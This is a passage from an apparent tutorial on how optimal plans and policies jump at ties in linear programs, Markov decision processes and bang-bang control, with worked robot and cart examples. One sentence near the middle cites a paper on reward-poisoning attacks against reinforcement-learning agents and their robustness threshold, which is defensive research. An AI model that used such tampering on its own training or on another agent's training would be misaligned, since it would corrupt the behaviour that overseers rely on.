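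The guarantee also holds only if amounts can be fractional. If the carpenter had to make whole stools and tables each week, with c = 0.5, the plan (3, 1) would remain a best plan from four days up to just under six. At six days the best plan would be six stools, and the best value would jump from 2.5 to 3.

### Changing a coefficient

Some abilities change how much of a resource an activity uses. Suppose the carpenter learns to waste less wood on tables, so that the number of planks per table, k, falls smoothly from 3 while c stays at 0.5. At first the best plan changes smoothly, from (3, 1) at k = 3 to about (2.67, 1.33) at k = 2.5, and it approaches (2, 2) as k nears 2. At k = 2 the plank limit is x + 2y ≤ 6. Its edge is parallel to the lines of equal profit, so every plan on the edge from (2, 2) to (0, 3) is optimal. Just below k = 2 the best plan jumps to about three tables and no stools,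 then changes smoothly again as the carpenter fits in more tables. The best value is 3 on both sides of the jump.

In other problems, changing a coefficient can make even the best value jump, as it did in Salas's example when the line tilted until it lay flat. *On the Complexity of Linear Programs with Parametric Constraint Matrices* (Boveroux, Carvalho and colleagues, 2026) shows that when one parameter alters several coefficients, the best value can rise and fall repeatedly. It also shows that finding the best value's highest or lowest point over a range of the parameter is NP-hard, meaning no known method is fast in every case.

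Istace and colleagues compare all three kinds of change in a model of a small power system with solar panels, a battery and a grid connection, which must meet demand at the lowest total cost. When they varied the price of grid electricity, which changes the objective, the lowest cost changed smoothly but electricity imports jumped. When they varied the limit on imports, the battery capacity in the best plan changed continuously. When they varied the efficiency of the panels, which is a coefficient, imports changed irregularly and sometimes jumped. The imports and battery capacity reported are the smallest among plans that tie for the lowest cost. This is a single model, but the pattern is what the theory predicts.

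### Perfect substitutes

Corner solutions can arise in consumer choice when two goods are perfect substitutes, meaning the buyer is always willing to exchange one for the other at the same rate. Suppose someone has 12 euros to spend on bottled water and doesn't care which of two brands it is. Brand A costs 2 euros a bottle. If brand B costs 2.01, the buyer takes six bottles of A and none of B. If B's price drops to 1.99, the buyer takes 6.03 bottles of B and none of A. The buyer gains 0.03 of a bottle, while the seller of B goes from no revenue to all 12 euros.

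A price is a coefficient in the budget constraint, so the price cut tilts the budget line past the slope of the buyer's indifference lines. Income is the limit on total spending, so raising it shifts the budget line without tilting it. With B at 1.99, an extra 60 cents buys about 0.3 more bottles of B, and the purchase grows in proportion to income.

A taste for variety can be written as a strictly concave payoff, which rules out ties for the best basket. If the payoff is log x + log y, for x bottles of A and y of B, the buyer always spends half the money on each brand. When the price of B drops from 2.01 to 1.99, the purchase of B rises from 2.985 bottles to 3.015. A payoff of x^0.99 + y^0.99, which gives variety only a little weight, is an intermediate case, and the same price cut raises the purchase of B from about 2.3 bottles to 3.7.

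### A small quadratic cost

The carpenter's payoff becomes curved in the same way if each further stool is slightly harder to sell than the last. Suppose this reduces the profit from x stools by kx²/2, where k now measures how quickly the difficulty grows. When k = 0.01, the reduction for three stools is only 0.045.

Along the edge from (0, 2) to (3, 1), each extra stool takes the place of a third of a table and so adds c − 1/3 − kx to the payoff. The carpenter should keep adding stools until that reaches zero, at

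x = (c − 1/3)/k

or until there are three. The number of stools now rises steadily from 0 to 3 as c goes from 1/3 to 1/3 + 3k, and the best plan lies partway along the edge, off the corner. It then stays at (3, 1) until c reaches 1 + 3k, and gets to four stools at 1 + 4k.

| Profit on a stool | Stools, no quadratic cost | Stools, k = 0.01 | Stools, k = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
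| 0.35 | 3 | 1.67 | 0.17 |
| 0.40 | 3 | 3 | 0.67 |
| 0.60 | 3 | 3 | 2.67 |
| 1.02 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 1.35 | 4 | 4 | 3.5 |

Istace and colleagues get a similar slope by accepting any plan within a small tolerance of the best value. They prove that the smallest amount of an activity among the acceptable plans then changes continuously with the payoff, however small the tolerance. For the carpenter, with a tolerance of 0.01, the smallest acceptable number of stools is 0 until c is about 0.337, and reaches 1 at 0.338 and 2 at 0.343. They argue that a tolerance is realistic because data and computer solutions are never exact. But the continuity depends on picking the acceptable plan with the smallest amount, and the choice still jumps if the carpenter takes whichever corner earns the most.

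The cost and the tolerance matter only near a tie. With k = 0.01, the carpenter's plan goes from no stools to three while c rises by 0.03, so adding the cost changes neither the plan at c = 0.3 nor the plan at c = 0.4.

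## Sequential decisions: how an optimal policy switches

The carpenter and the delivery robot each made a single decision, but in many problems each choice affects the situation in which the agent makes the next one. A robot that breaks a wheel on today's shortcut has fewer options tomorrow. The standard model of such problems is the Markov decision process, which most of reinforcement learning uses. Finding the best policy in this model is a linear program, so the best policy can jump for the same reason the carpenter's best plan did.

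### States, actions and long-run value

A Markov decision process has a set of states, which are the situations the agent can be in, and a set of actions. Taking action a in state s gives a reward R(s, a) and leads to each possible next state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a). Neither depends on how the agent reached s. A reward that arrives t steps from now is multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is at least 0 and less than 1. The agent tries to maximize the expected sum of these discounted rewards.

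Suppose the delivery robot carries one parcel a day and is either sound or damaged. A sound robot can take the safe route, earn 6 and stay sound. It can also take the shortcut, which succeeds with probability p. Success earns 10 and failure earns −2, as before, but failure now also damages the robot. A damaged robot can spend a day in the workshop, which earns nothing and makes it sound again, or carry light parcels, which earns 2 a day and leaves it damaged. Let γ be 0.75.

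The long-run value of an action, written Q(s, a), is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of acting optimally afterwards:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ × Σ P(s′ | s, a) × V(s′)

Here V(s′), the best value in state s′, is the highest Q(s′, a′) over all actions a′. In each state, an optimal policy takes an action with the highest Q, so each state has its own best-action set and action gap.

A robot that always takes the safe route earns 6/(1 − 0.75) = 24 in total. If that is the best policy, a damaged robot is worth 0.75 × 24 = 18, because it first loses a day in the workshop. A failed shortcut therefore loses a further 0.75 × (24 − 18) = 4.5, so the value of failure falls from −2 to −6.5. Substituting this into the formula raises the indifference point from p = 2/3 to 12.5/16.5, or about 0.758. At p = 0.70, a robot should take the shortcut if it has only one parcel to deliver, but the safe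 route if it has to work again tomorrow.

### Policies as corners

The occupancy measure of a policy, as Karwowski and colleagues define it, is the discounted frequency with which the policy takes each action in each state. For a robot that starts out sound, with p = 2/3, the deterministic policies (those that never randomize) have these frequencies:

| Policy | Safe route | Shortcut | Workshop | Limping on |
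|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the safe route | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shortcut, then workshop after a failure | 0 | 3.2 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Shortcut, then limping on after a failure | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Every row adds up to 1/(1 − 0.75) = 4. A policy's total reward is the sum of its frequencies, each multiplied by the reward for that action, so it is a weighted sum like the carpenter's profit.

The limits on the frequencies are linear too. As Wu and colleagues set out, the frequency of being in a state must equal the probability of starting there plus γ times the frequency of arriving there from anywhere. For the damaged state this means

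workshop + limping = 0.75 × (shortcut/3 + limping)

Any nonnegative frequencies that satisfy such an equation for each state belong to some policy, so finding the best policy is a linear program.

The allowed frequencies here form a triangle whose corners are the three rows of the table. Two of the four deterministic policies share a corner because both always take the safe route, where the robot is never damaged, and they differ only in what they would do if it were. A robot that chooses its route by coin toss each morning while undamaged takes each route 1.78 times and visits the workshop 0.44 times, which is a point on the edge between the first two corners.

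Karwowski and colleagues prove that the allowed frequencies are always the weighted averages of the deterministic policies' frequencies. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) similarly proves that, in problems that count the average cost per step instead of a discounted sum, the corners are exactly the deterministic policies, provided that every policy settles into a single long-run pattern. A policy that randomizes in some state cannot be a corner, because its frequencies are a mixture of those of two other policies that choose differently there.

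So some deterministic policy is always best, and a maximizer's behaviour moves from corner to corner as the problem changes. A problem with 50 states and 4 actions has about 10³⁰ deterministic policies, too many to list, but the geometry is the same. If the agent may start in any state, neighbouring corners are policies that differ in exactly one state, so the best policy changes in one state at a time unless several ties coincide.

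### Changing the reward

A change in the rewards turns the profit arrow but doesn't move the corners. Suppose p stays at 2/3 and the payoff for a successful shortcut rises from 10. The policy of shortcuts and repairs is worth 3.2r, where r is the expected reward of a day on the shortcut. This equals the safe route's 24 when r = 7.5, which corresponds to a payoff of 12.25 for success. Raising that payoff from 12.24 to 12.26 switches the robot from never taking the shortcut to taking it every day the robot is sound, a policy worth 0.02 more than the safe route.

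In an example from Wu and colleagues, a leader steers a follower by adding rewards to the environment. The follower moves around a small grid with one goal worth 3 and another worth 2, and the leader can place a bonus of up to 1 on the way to the goal worth 2. The leader gets 1 if the follower passes the bonus and nothing otherwise. With any bonus below 1, the follower heads for the goal worth 3. With a bonus of 1, the two paths tie, and the leader's payoff depends on how the follower breaks the tie. Wu and colleagues recommend keeping some distance from ties, but the budget in this example is too small for that, though 1.1 would be enough.

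### Changing the discount factor

A higher discount factor γ gives later rewards more weight. If an agent can have 1 now or 2 one step later, the later reward is worth 2γ now, so the two tie at γ = 0.5. At 0.49 the agent takes the 1, and at 0.51 it waits.

For a problem with finitely many states and actions, a classical result of David Blackwell implies that the discount factors from 0 to 1 split into a finite number of segments, each with its own optimal policy. The last segment runs up to 1, so past some discount factor the same policy stays optimal however much weight the future gets. *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control* (2026) restates Blackwell's result and extends parts of the theory to agents that care about risk.

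Unlike the carpenter, an agent can return to a policy it has left. Suppose option A pays 3 now, nothing at the next step and 16 at the step after, while option B pays 16 at the next step and nothing else. A is better by 3 − 16γ + 16γ², which is positive below γ = 0.25 and above γ = 0.75 and negative in between. As γ rises, the agent switches from A to B and back to A, because the options' values aren't linear in γ. *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (2023) proves that even the policy that is optimal on the last segment can be optimal at a low discount factor, then not, then optimal again.

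Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), gives an upper limit on how often this can happen. In a problem with n states, two policies can tie at no more than 2n − 1 values of γ between 0 and 1, unless they are equally good at every γ.

Turner says that a reward function has an optimal policy shift at γ if the set of optimal policies there differs from the set just below γ. Such a shift need not change what a maximizer does. If option A's immediate reward were 4 instead of 3, its advantage over B would be 4(1 − 2γ)², which is zero at γ = 0.5 and positive everywhere else. The tie at γ = 0.5 counts as a shift, but A is the better option on both sides of it.

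Turner also characterizes the deterministic environments (those where each action has a certain result) in which the discount factor can matter. Rewards belong to states in this setting. Some reward function makes the best action in a state S change with γ exactly when the agent can move from S to a state A or a state B, can move from B to a state C but not from A to C, and at least one of these conditions holds:

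- the agent cannot move directly from S to C
- the agent can neither stay in A nor move from A to B.

In the simplest case, the reward is 1 in A and 2 in C, and the agent can reach C only through B. If the agent could go straight from S to C, going through B would make sense only if B itself gave a reward. With rewards of 1 in A, 0.99 in B and 0.9 in C, and nothing afterwards, an agent prefers B followed by C once γ is above about 0.011. The second condition rules out cases where the agent could do better by staying in A or skipping B.

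Turner considers these conditions easy to meet, so most deterministic environments allow shifts. Turner also conjectures that most reward functions in such an environment have a shift, but this remains unproven. Some reward functions have none, such as those that reward only one state, because the shortest path to that state is best at every γ. When outcomes are random, a single rewarded state can still produce a shift. An action that reaches the rewarded state with probability one half, and otherwise leads to a dead end, ties at γ = 0.5 with an action that is certain to reach it one step later.

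### Changing an ability

An ability usually enters through the transition probabilities, which are coefficients in the equations for the frequencies, like the planks per table in the carpenter's problem. When the robot's p rises, the corner for shortcuts and repairs moves, from 3.2 shortcut days and 0.8 workshop days at p = 2/3 to about 3.39 and 0.61 at p = 0.76. With the payoff for success back at 10, the policies compare as follows:

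| Chance of success | Always the safe route | Shortcut and workshop | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 24 | 20.9 | Safe route |
| 0.75 | 24 | 23.6 | Safe route |
| 0.76 | 24 | 24.1 | Shortcut and workshop |
| 0.80 | 24 | 26.4 | Shortcut and workshop |
| 0.90 | 24 | 32.7 | Shortcut and workshop |

If γ is below 1, the corners move continuously with the transition probabilities, so the best value is also continuous and only the choice jumps.

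In the treadmill example from Ingebrand and colleagues, the transitions themselves jump. Until the agent is faster than the belt, every policy has zero frequency in the upper room, where the reward is 10. Once it is faster, a set of new corners appears at once, so the best reward jumps along with the choice.

The example leaves out how long the crossing takes. Suppose the belt is 10 metres long and runs at 1 metre per second, the discount factor is 0.99 per second, and the agent can collect the lower room's reward of 1 immediately. If the agent's speed is 1.01 metres per second, the crossing takes 1,000 seconds, and a reward of 10 after that wait is worth less than 0.001 today. The two rooms tie at a speed of about 1.044 metres per second, when the crossing takes 229 seconds. The agent's choice still switches abruptly there, but the value of its best choice stays at 1 up to the tie and then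 rises continuously, reaching about 3.7 at 1.1 metres per second and 9 at 2. So the payoff jumps only if the agent doesn't discount the time spent crossing.

### From rewards to values to policies

Xu traces the effect of a small change in reward through each stage of the problem. Let δ be the largest change in any reward and D the largest change in any long-run value Q. The value of an action can change because its immediate reward changes, by at most δ, or because the best value of the next state changes, by at most D, which counts for only γD. So D is at most δ + γD, which rearranges to

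D ≤ δ/(1 − γ)

With γ = 0.99, changing the rewards by 0.001 changes the long-run values by at most 0.1. The values are therefore continuous in the rewards, although the possible effect grows as the agent looks further ahead.

The condition for the policy to be continuous is the same as for a single choice. Xu proves that the policy is continuous if every state has a single best action, for the original rewards and for all rewards close to them. If the list of actions is finite, small enough changes in reward then don't change the policy at all.

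At a tie, the policy is discontinuous. Suppose actions a₁ and a₂ tie in some state and the policy takes a₁. Xu's proof raises the long-run value of a₂ in that state by a small amount ε, leaves the values of the other tied actions alone, and then works backwards to the rewards that would produce these values:

R(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ × Σ P(s′ | s, a) × V(s′)

Each of these rewards differs from the original by at most (1 + γ)ε, and under them a₂ is the only best action in that state. Since ε can be arbitrarily small, so can the change in rewards that makes the optimal policy switch.

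The robot with p = 2/3 and a payoff of 12.25 for success is at such a tie, with both routes worth 24. To make the shortcut worth 24.01, Xu's method raises the shortcut's expected daily reward from 7.5 to 7.505, lowers the safe route's from 6 to 5.9925, and lowers the reward for a day in the workshop by 0.0075. Each change is smaller than 1.75 × 0.01, as the proof requires.

Xu shows that a policy randomizing equally among all the best actions also jumps, for example from 50% on each of two actions to 100% on one. Xu also proves that a policy changes gradually if it earns a reward for randomness in addition to the usual payoffs.

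### A margin of safety

The bound on Q also shows when a change in reward is too small to matter. Suppose the best action in a state leads the runner-up by an action gap g. The gap can shrink by at most twice the largest change in value, so the best action stays best as long as 2δ/(1 − γ) is less than g, that is, as long as

δ < g(1 − γ)/2

With g = 1 and γ = 0.99, the margin is 0.005. The guarantee covers the whole policy only if g is the smallest gap across all states.

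No better guarantee is possible in general. Take an agent with γ = 0.99 that permanently chooses between a job paying 1 a day and a job paying 0.99 a day. The jobs are worth 100 and 99, so the gap is 1. If the pay for the first job falls by 0.005 a day and the pay for the second rises by 0.005, both are worth 99.5.

The real margin is often wider than the formula guarantees. At p = 2/3, with a payoff of 10 for success, the robot's safe route is worth 24, and a day on the shortcut followed by optimal behaviour is worth 22.5. The formula guarantees that the safe route stays optimal for payoff changes of up to 0.19. The smallest change that produces a tie is 0.6, which gives payoffs of 5.4 for the safe route, 6.6 for the shortcut and 0.6 for the workshop.

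*A Geometric Theory of Decision Boundaries in Structured Markov Decision Processes* (2026) similarly proves that when the long-run values shift slightly, the best action can change only in states with a small gap, which lie along the boundaries between regions with different best actions. *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (2020) applies the idea to an attacker who tampers with the rewards while an agent learns. If the attacker can alter each reward only by less than a certain threshold, the agent still learns the right policy. The paper recommends designing rewards so that good and bad actions are far apart in value.

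Changes in ability have a similar margin, but it can be much narrower. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no two states differ in value by more than 1/(1 − γ). By the same reasoning, an improvement that shifts at most a probability η from some next states to others changes any long-run value by at most γη/(1 − γ)². With g = 1 and γ = 0.99, the guarantee covers only shifts below about 0.00005. This is the worst case, in which the improvement affects every step and the next states differ in value as much as they can.

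### Are ties too rare to matter?

Unless two policies collect the same rewards, the reward functions that make them tie form a surface with no volume, so a reward function picked at random almost never makes them tie exactly. One could conclude that Xu's discontinuities are a curiosity.

A parameter that moves through a range may have to cross a tie. If one action is best at the start of the range and another at the end, and their values change continuously, the first action's lead must pass through zero somewhere in between. A robot whose p rises continuously from 0.6 to 0.9 must pass through the tie at 0.758. But because ties are rare, an agent at a fixed level of ability is probably not close to one, so a tiny change is unlikely to affect its best action.

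Some rewards also produce ties without any coincidence. Xu treats a language model's writing as a Markov decision process in which the state is the text so far and each action adds a token (a word or part of a word). If the model earns 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, every line of reasoning that reliably ends in the correct answer is worth the same. Xu points out that a small penalty for length then makes the shortest one uniquely best. This holds however small the penalty is, so the best policy jumps as soon as the penalty is above zero.

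That argument holds only if the long and short versions are equally reliable. If 2,000 tokens of reasoning give a 95% chance of a correct answer and 200 tokens give 90%, the short version is better only when the penalty exceeds 0.05/1,800, or about 0.00003 per token. The argument also assumes that a reward counts the same after a long answer as after a short one. Xu's theorems assume a discount factor below 1, which already favours the short answer slightly, so exact ties then arise only between answers of the same length.

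Many ties are harmless unless someone cares which path the agent takes. On an open grid, going right and then up leads to the same place as going up and then right. *Optimal Navigation in Stochastic and Disordered Gridworlds* (2026) finds such ties wherever the grid's symmetry makes two moves equally good, and measures how often random irregularities in the environment change the best move. Wu and colleagues give an example in which two paths to each goal collect exactly the same rewards, so no bonus the leader can place will make the follower's best path unique.

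### What one switch does to everything after it

When p rises from 0.75 to 0.76, the robot changes its action only when it is sound, taking the shortcut instead of the safe route. Over a long period, this changes where it spends its time. At p = 0.75 it delivers 100 parcels in 100 days and never goes to the workshop. At p = 0.76 it spends about 19 days in every 100 in the workshop, delivers about 61 parcels and loses 19.

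It also earns less on average, 5.74 a day instead of 6. The new policy is still best for this robot because, with γ = 0.75, the first few days count for most of the total, and the robot starts out sound. A robot with the same p and a discount factor above about 0.78 would stay on the safe route.

The switch doesn't cause switches in other states. The optimal value of the sound state is continuous at the tie, so the long-run values of actions in other states don't jump, and the optimal action in each of those states changes only at a tie between actions there. But how often the agent visits each state does jump.

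This makes small losses from wrong choices near a tie add up. At p = 2/3, a robot that wrongly takes the shortcut loses the action gap of 1.5 each time. It does so 3.2 times in discounted terms, for a total loss of 4.8, which is the difference between 24 and the 19.2 that the shortcut policy earns. With γ = 0.99, an agent that makes the same mistake at every step can lose up to 4, even if the gap is only 0.04.

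A switch can also lead the agent into states where its behaviour has never mattered before. Below p = 0.758 the robot is never damaged, so a programming error that makes it keep going when damaged, instead of heading to the workshop, would not affect any delivery. If the robot has this error when it starts taking the shortcut at p = 0.76, the chance that it is still undamaged after ten days is about 6%.

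## Bang-bang control: full on, then full off

The carpenter and the delivery robot made decisions once a week or once a day, but a motor needs a setting at every instant. That setting can lie anywhere between two limits, but the best plan often uses only the limits and switches from one to the other. Engineers call this bang-bang control. Domínguez Corella and Wachsmuth (2023) explain in *Stability and genericity of bang-bang controls in affine problems* that the name comes from relays, which make one bang when they switch on and another when they switch off.

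### A system with a bounded control

Let s be the state of the system, a list of numbers such as its position and speed. Let a be the control, which can take any value from −1 to 1. Suppose that the state changes at the rate

ds/dt = f(s) + g(s) × a

The function f describes how the state changes when the control a is zero, and g describes how strongly the control affects each number in the state. Both can be complicated functions of s, but halving a always halves the control's effect. Many machines fit this description, because a force changes an object's speed in proportion to the force's strength.

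The agent maximizes the total over time of r(s) − c(a), where r(s) is the reward per second for being in state s and c(a) is the penalty per second for using control a. Suppose for now that c(a) = 0 for every a.

### The maximum principle

A setting affects every state that follows it. In 1956 the Russian mathematician Lev Pontryagin and his students found a condition for the best setting that applies to each instant separately, without comparing whole plans. It is now called the maximum principle, and they first used it to maximize the final speed of a rocket.

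The method attaches a price to each number in the state. The price is the rate at which the best total reward from now on would rise if that number rose slightly. Mathematicians call the list of prices the costate and write it p. The value of a change in the state is then each price multiplied by the rate at which its number is changing, all added together. Adding the immediate reward gives a quantity called the Hamiltonian:

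H = r(s) − c(a) + p · (f(s) + g(s) × a)

It plays the same part as the long-run value Q in a Markov decision process.

Each price falls over time at a rate equal to the increase in H per unit increase in the corresponding number, much as an investment loses value when it pays out income.

According to the maximum principle, at every instant of an optimal plan the control has whichever allowed value makes H largest, given the current state and prices. If the control costs nothing, a appears in H only in the term p · g(s) × a. Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues (2021), in *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?*, point out that the problem at each instant is then a simple linear program:

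maximize φ × a, subject to −1 ≤ a ≤ 1, where φ = p · g(s)

There is only one amount to choose, so the allowed region is a line segment with corners −1 and 1. The number φ is called the switching function. The best setting is 1 when φ is positive and −1 when φ is negative. When φ is zero, all settings are equally good. Since φ changes continuously as the system moves, the control stays at one limit until φ passes through zero, then flips to the other.

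Liberzon stresses in a textbook on optimal control that the principle is only a necessary condition. An optimal plan must satisfy it, but a plan that satisfies it may not be optimal, and some problems have no optimal plan.

### Stopping a cart as fast as possible

A cart on a straight track is 1 metre from a mark and rolling towards it at 1 metre per second. It has to stop on the mark as soon as possible. The motor can accelerate the cart in either direction by at most u metres per second squared.

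Let the mark be at position 0, so that the cart starts at x = 1 with velocity v = −1. Since only time matters, the reward is −1 per second. With a now between −u and u, the Hamiltonian is

H = −1 + P × v + W × a

where P is the price of position and W the price of velocity. Position doesn't appear in H, so P never changes. Velocity appears only in P × v, so W falls at the constant rate P. On a graph against time, W is therefore a straight line, which can cross zero at most once. The motor runs at full power in one direction and then, if W crosses zero, at full power in the other.

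W can't stay at zero for any length of time. If it did, its slope P would be zero too, and H would equal −1, but the principle also requires H to be 0 throughout a fastest plan.

If u is 0.4, P starts at about 3.16 and W at about 10.4. The cart would finish about 0.03 seconds sooner if it started 1 centimetre further away, and about 0.1 seconds sooner if it approached 1 centimetre per second more slowly. Both changes help because the cart is moving too fast to stop at the mark. W falls by 3.16 every second and reaches zero after 3.29 seconds. The motor pushes against the cart's original motion until then, and the other way afterwards.

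The cart stops after 2.5 seconds, 25 centimetres past the mark. The motor keeps pushing in the same direction, so the cart rolls back, and halfway to the mark the motor reverses to slow it down. The cart stops on the mark after a total of 4.08 seconds.

There is a simpler way to state the rule. A cart with speed v needs a distance of v²/(2u) to stop. If it is heading for the mark and has more distance than that, it should accelerate, and otherwise it should brake. On a graph of velocity against position, the boundary between the two cases is the curve

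x = −v|v|/(2u)

which consists of two half-parabolas that meet at the origin. Engineers call it the switching curve, or the switching surface when the state contains more than two numbers. To the right of the curve the motor pushes left, and to the left of it the motor pushes right. Romano and Curti (2019), in *Analytic Solution of the Time-Optimal Control of a Double Integrator*, prove step by step that this rule is optimal from every starting point, and give a formula for the shortest time.

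The rule extends to some larger systems. Liberzon considers linear systems with several controls, each with its own limits. In a linear system, f(s) is a weighted sum of the numbers in the state and g is constant. If each control could steer the whole system by itself, the fastest plan uses only the limits and switches a finite number of times. Without that condition, some fastest plans may use intermediate settings, but at least one uses only the limits, just as the best solutions of a linear program include a corner.

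### A stronger motor

At 1 metre per second, the cart needs 1/(2u) metres to stop, which is exactly the metre it has when u = 0.5. A weaker motor should start by braking, and a stronger one by accelerating. The shortest total times are

T = (1 + √(2 − 4u))/u for u up to 0.5

T = (√(2 + 4u) − 1)/u for u above 0.5

| Maximum acceleration u | Distance needed to stop | First action | Motor reverses after | Total time |
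|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 1.25 m | Full braking | 3.29 s | 4.08 s |
| 0.49 | 1.02 m | Full braking | 2.24 s | 2.45 s |
| 0.50 | 1.00 m | Full braking | Never | 2.00 s |
| 0.51 | 0.98 m | Full acceleration | 0.01 s | 1.98 s |
| 0.60 | 0.83 m | Full acceleration | 0.08 s | 1.83 s |

The first action flips from one extreme to the other as u passes 0.5, but the journey barely changes. With u = 0.51, the cart accelerates for only a hundredth of a second and then brakes for the rest of the trip. With u = 0.49, it brakes, overshoots by 2 centimetres and comes back. As u approaches 0.5 from either side, the journey approaches two seconds of steady braking.

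The flip has such a small effect because the switching curve moves smoothly as u changes. For carts approaching at 1 metre per second, the curve is 1.02 metres from the mark when u = 0.49 and 0.98 metres when u = 0.51, so only carts between those two distances change from braking to accelerating. The delivery robot with one parcel faced a single situation, so its whole policy switched at once, whereas the cart's policy covers a continuum of states and this increase in u changes the direction of the push only in a thin strip of them.

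The total time falls steeply just below u = 0.5. It drops by 0.45 seconds between u = 0.49 and 0.50, but by only 0.02 seconds between 0.50 and 0.51. The fall is steep because the overshoot shrinks in proportion to the motor's shortfall, while the time needed to come back shrinks with the square root of the overshoot. At u = 0.49 the cart takes 0.41 seconds to come back 2 centimetres, and at u = 0.4999 it takes 0.04 seconds to come back 0.2 millimetres. Anyone who tested the cart only at 0.49 and 0.50 might mistake the steep fall for a jump.

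Domínguez Corella and Wachsmuth prove that if a bang-bang plan is strictly better than every other plan, a small change in the objective moves the best plan only a small distance. They measure the distance between two plans by adding up the difference between their settings over time, so a plan that flips from −0.5 to 0.5 a hundredth of a second late is only 0.01 away from a plan that flips on time. They also prove that adding a weighted sum of the settings to the objective, for almost any choice of small weights, produces a problem with a strictly best bang-bang plan.

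Plans with intermediate settings don't have this stability. A motor that flips rapidly between full forward and full reverse can produce almost the same result as an idle one, although their settings differ at every instant. A tiny change in the objective can therefore make rapid flipping better than idling.

Other results cover changes in the system itself, such as a stronger motor. *Structural stability for bang–singular–bang extremals in the minimum time problem* (2013) gives conditions under which the fastest path and its switching times vary smoothly with a parameter. Poggiolini's *Structural stability of bang-bang trajectories with a double switching time* (2016) shows that small changes also preserve the pattern of extremes when two switches coincide, although the switches may then occur at different times.

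### When the destination jumps

These stability results follow a single plan as the problem changes. They don't rule out a jump to a completely different plan that has caught up with it. Suppose the cart is at rest and can park at a mark 1 metre to its left or at another 4 metres to its right. Unloading takes one second longer at the left mark. A cart that starts and ends at rest needs 2√(d/u) seconds to travel d metres, so the total times are

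left: 2/√u + 1

right: 4/√u

The two times are equal at u = 4, at two seconds each. At u = 3.9 the left mark is quicker to reach, at 2.01 seconds against 2.03, and at u = 4.1 the right mark is quicker, at 1.98 against 1.99. The cart's best destination therefore moves by 5 metres, although switching saves almost no time near the tie.

Here too, the boundary between starting positions that favour one mark and those that favour the other moves smoothly as u rises. But two carts that start just either side of this boundary end up 5 metres apart, whereas carts just either side of the switching curve in the stopping problem follow nearly the same path. A flipped action therefore changes the outcome only if the tied actions lead to different places.

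### Jumps over time and jumps in ability

The cart with u = 0.4 reverses its motor after 3.29 seconds because it has crossed the switching curve. The reversal looks abrupt, but neither the cart's ability nor its policy has changed. When engineers raise u from 0.49 to 0.51, the curve itself moves past the cart's starting state.

An observer has to compare actions in the same state to tell the two apart. If someone puts the u = 0.4 cart back at 1 metre with a speed of 1 metre per second, it will brake again, but the upgraded cart will accelerate in that state. A record of actions over time may mix both kinds of change. If the cart's battery weakens during the day, for example, the reversals within each trip are part of its policy, but a different first action from the same start in the evening results from the weaker motor.

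### Singular arcs and chattering

The control has to be at a limit only when the switching function isn't zero. If the function stays at zero for a while, every setting gives the same value in the linear program at each of those instants, so the program doesn't determine which setting is best. Engineers call such a stretch a singular arc.

Liberzon gives an example that can be pictured as a raft on a river. The current flows at 1 − y² metres per second, where y is the raft's distance from the middle in metres, and the raft can steer sideways at up to 1 metre per second. It starts in the middle and has to reach a point 1 metre directly downstream as soon as possible. The best plan is not to steer at all, which takes one second, because any steering moves the raft into slower water. The control therefore stays at zero, halfway between its limits.

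A raft that could steer only at full speed to the left or right would have to zigzag. If it stayed within 0.1 metres of the middle, it would take about 1.003 seconds. Halving the width of the zigzag cuts the delay to about a quarter but doubles the number of turns. There is always a faster plan with more turns, so no plan is the best.

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) define chattering as infinitely many switches in a finite time. Chattering can be optimal even without a singular arc. In Fuller's problem, which Liberzon also describes, the cart has u = 1 and minimizes its squared distance from the mark, added up over time, instead of the time taken. The optimal plan reverses the motor infinitely often before the cart comes to rest, at intervals that shrink by a constant factor. The motor reverses when the remaining distance is about 0.445v², but the cart needs 0.5v² to stop, so it overshoots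 each time, by a smaller amount than before.

In both problems, the penalty per second is the distance raised to some power. A power of 0 makes the penalty 1 per second, which gives the minimum-time problem, and a power of 2 gives Fuller's problem. According to Liberzon, the optimal plan has at most one switch for powers up to about 0.35 and infinitely many above that. A smooth change in the objective can therefore change the number of switches abruptly.

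Chattering also occurs when a computer applies a bang-bang rule in small time steps. The lecture notes *Time-optimal control* simulate a cart that starts 1 metre from the mark and moves away from it at 1 metre per second. In theory the motor reverses once. In the simulation it reverses after about 2.2 seconds, then keeps reversing very rapidly from about 3.5 seconds on, when the cart is almost at the mark. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026) describes the same problem for a drone that flies along the centreline of a narrow gate and alternates between maximum and minimum thrust. The paper's method adds the midpoint between the limits as a third option.

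### Three costs of action

So far the control has had no cost. With a cost c(a), the problem at each instant is to maximize φ × a − c(a), and the shape of c determines whether the best setting jumps.

Seyde and colleagues compare three cases. In one, the control has no cost and is bang-bang. In another, the cost is the absolute value |a|, a reasonable model of a thruster that burns fuel in proportion to its thrust. The best control is then off when φ is between −1 and 1 and fully on otherwise, which engineers call bang-off-bang control. This is again a linear program, now with three corners (full reverse, off and full forward), and the control jumps from one corner to the next when φ passes −1 or 1.

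If the cost is a², the payoff φa − a² is strictly concave in a. Its slope, φ − 2a, is zero at a = φ/2, so the best setting is φ/2, or the nearest limit if φ/2 lies outside the range. The best setting therefore changes without jumps as φ changes smoothly.

| Switching function φ | No cost | Cost \|a\| | Cost a² |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | −1 | 0 | −0.05 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0 | 0.45 |
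| 1.1 | 1 | 1 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Even with a cost of this kind, the control can still reach its limits, as the last row shows. Tzortzoglou, Beaver and Malikopoulos (2026) study how to minimize the energy used by a system like the cart, given a fixed deadline and limits on both its state and its control. When those limits matter, the best plan combines periods of full power, coasting and intermediate power.

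### Bang-bang policies in reinforcement learning

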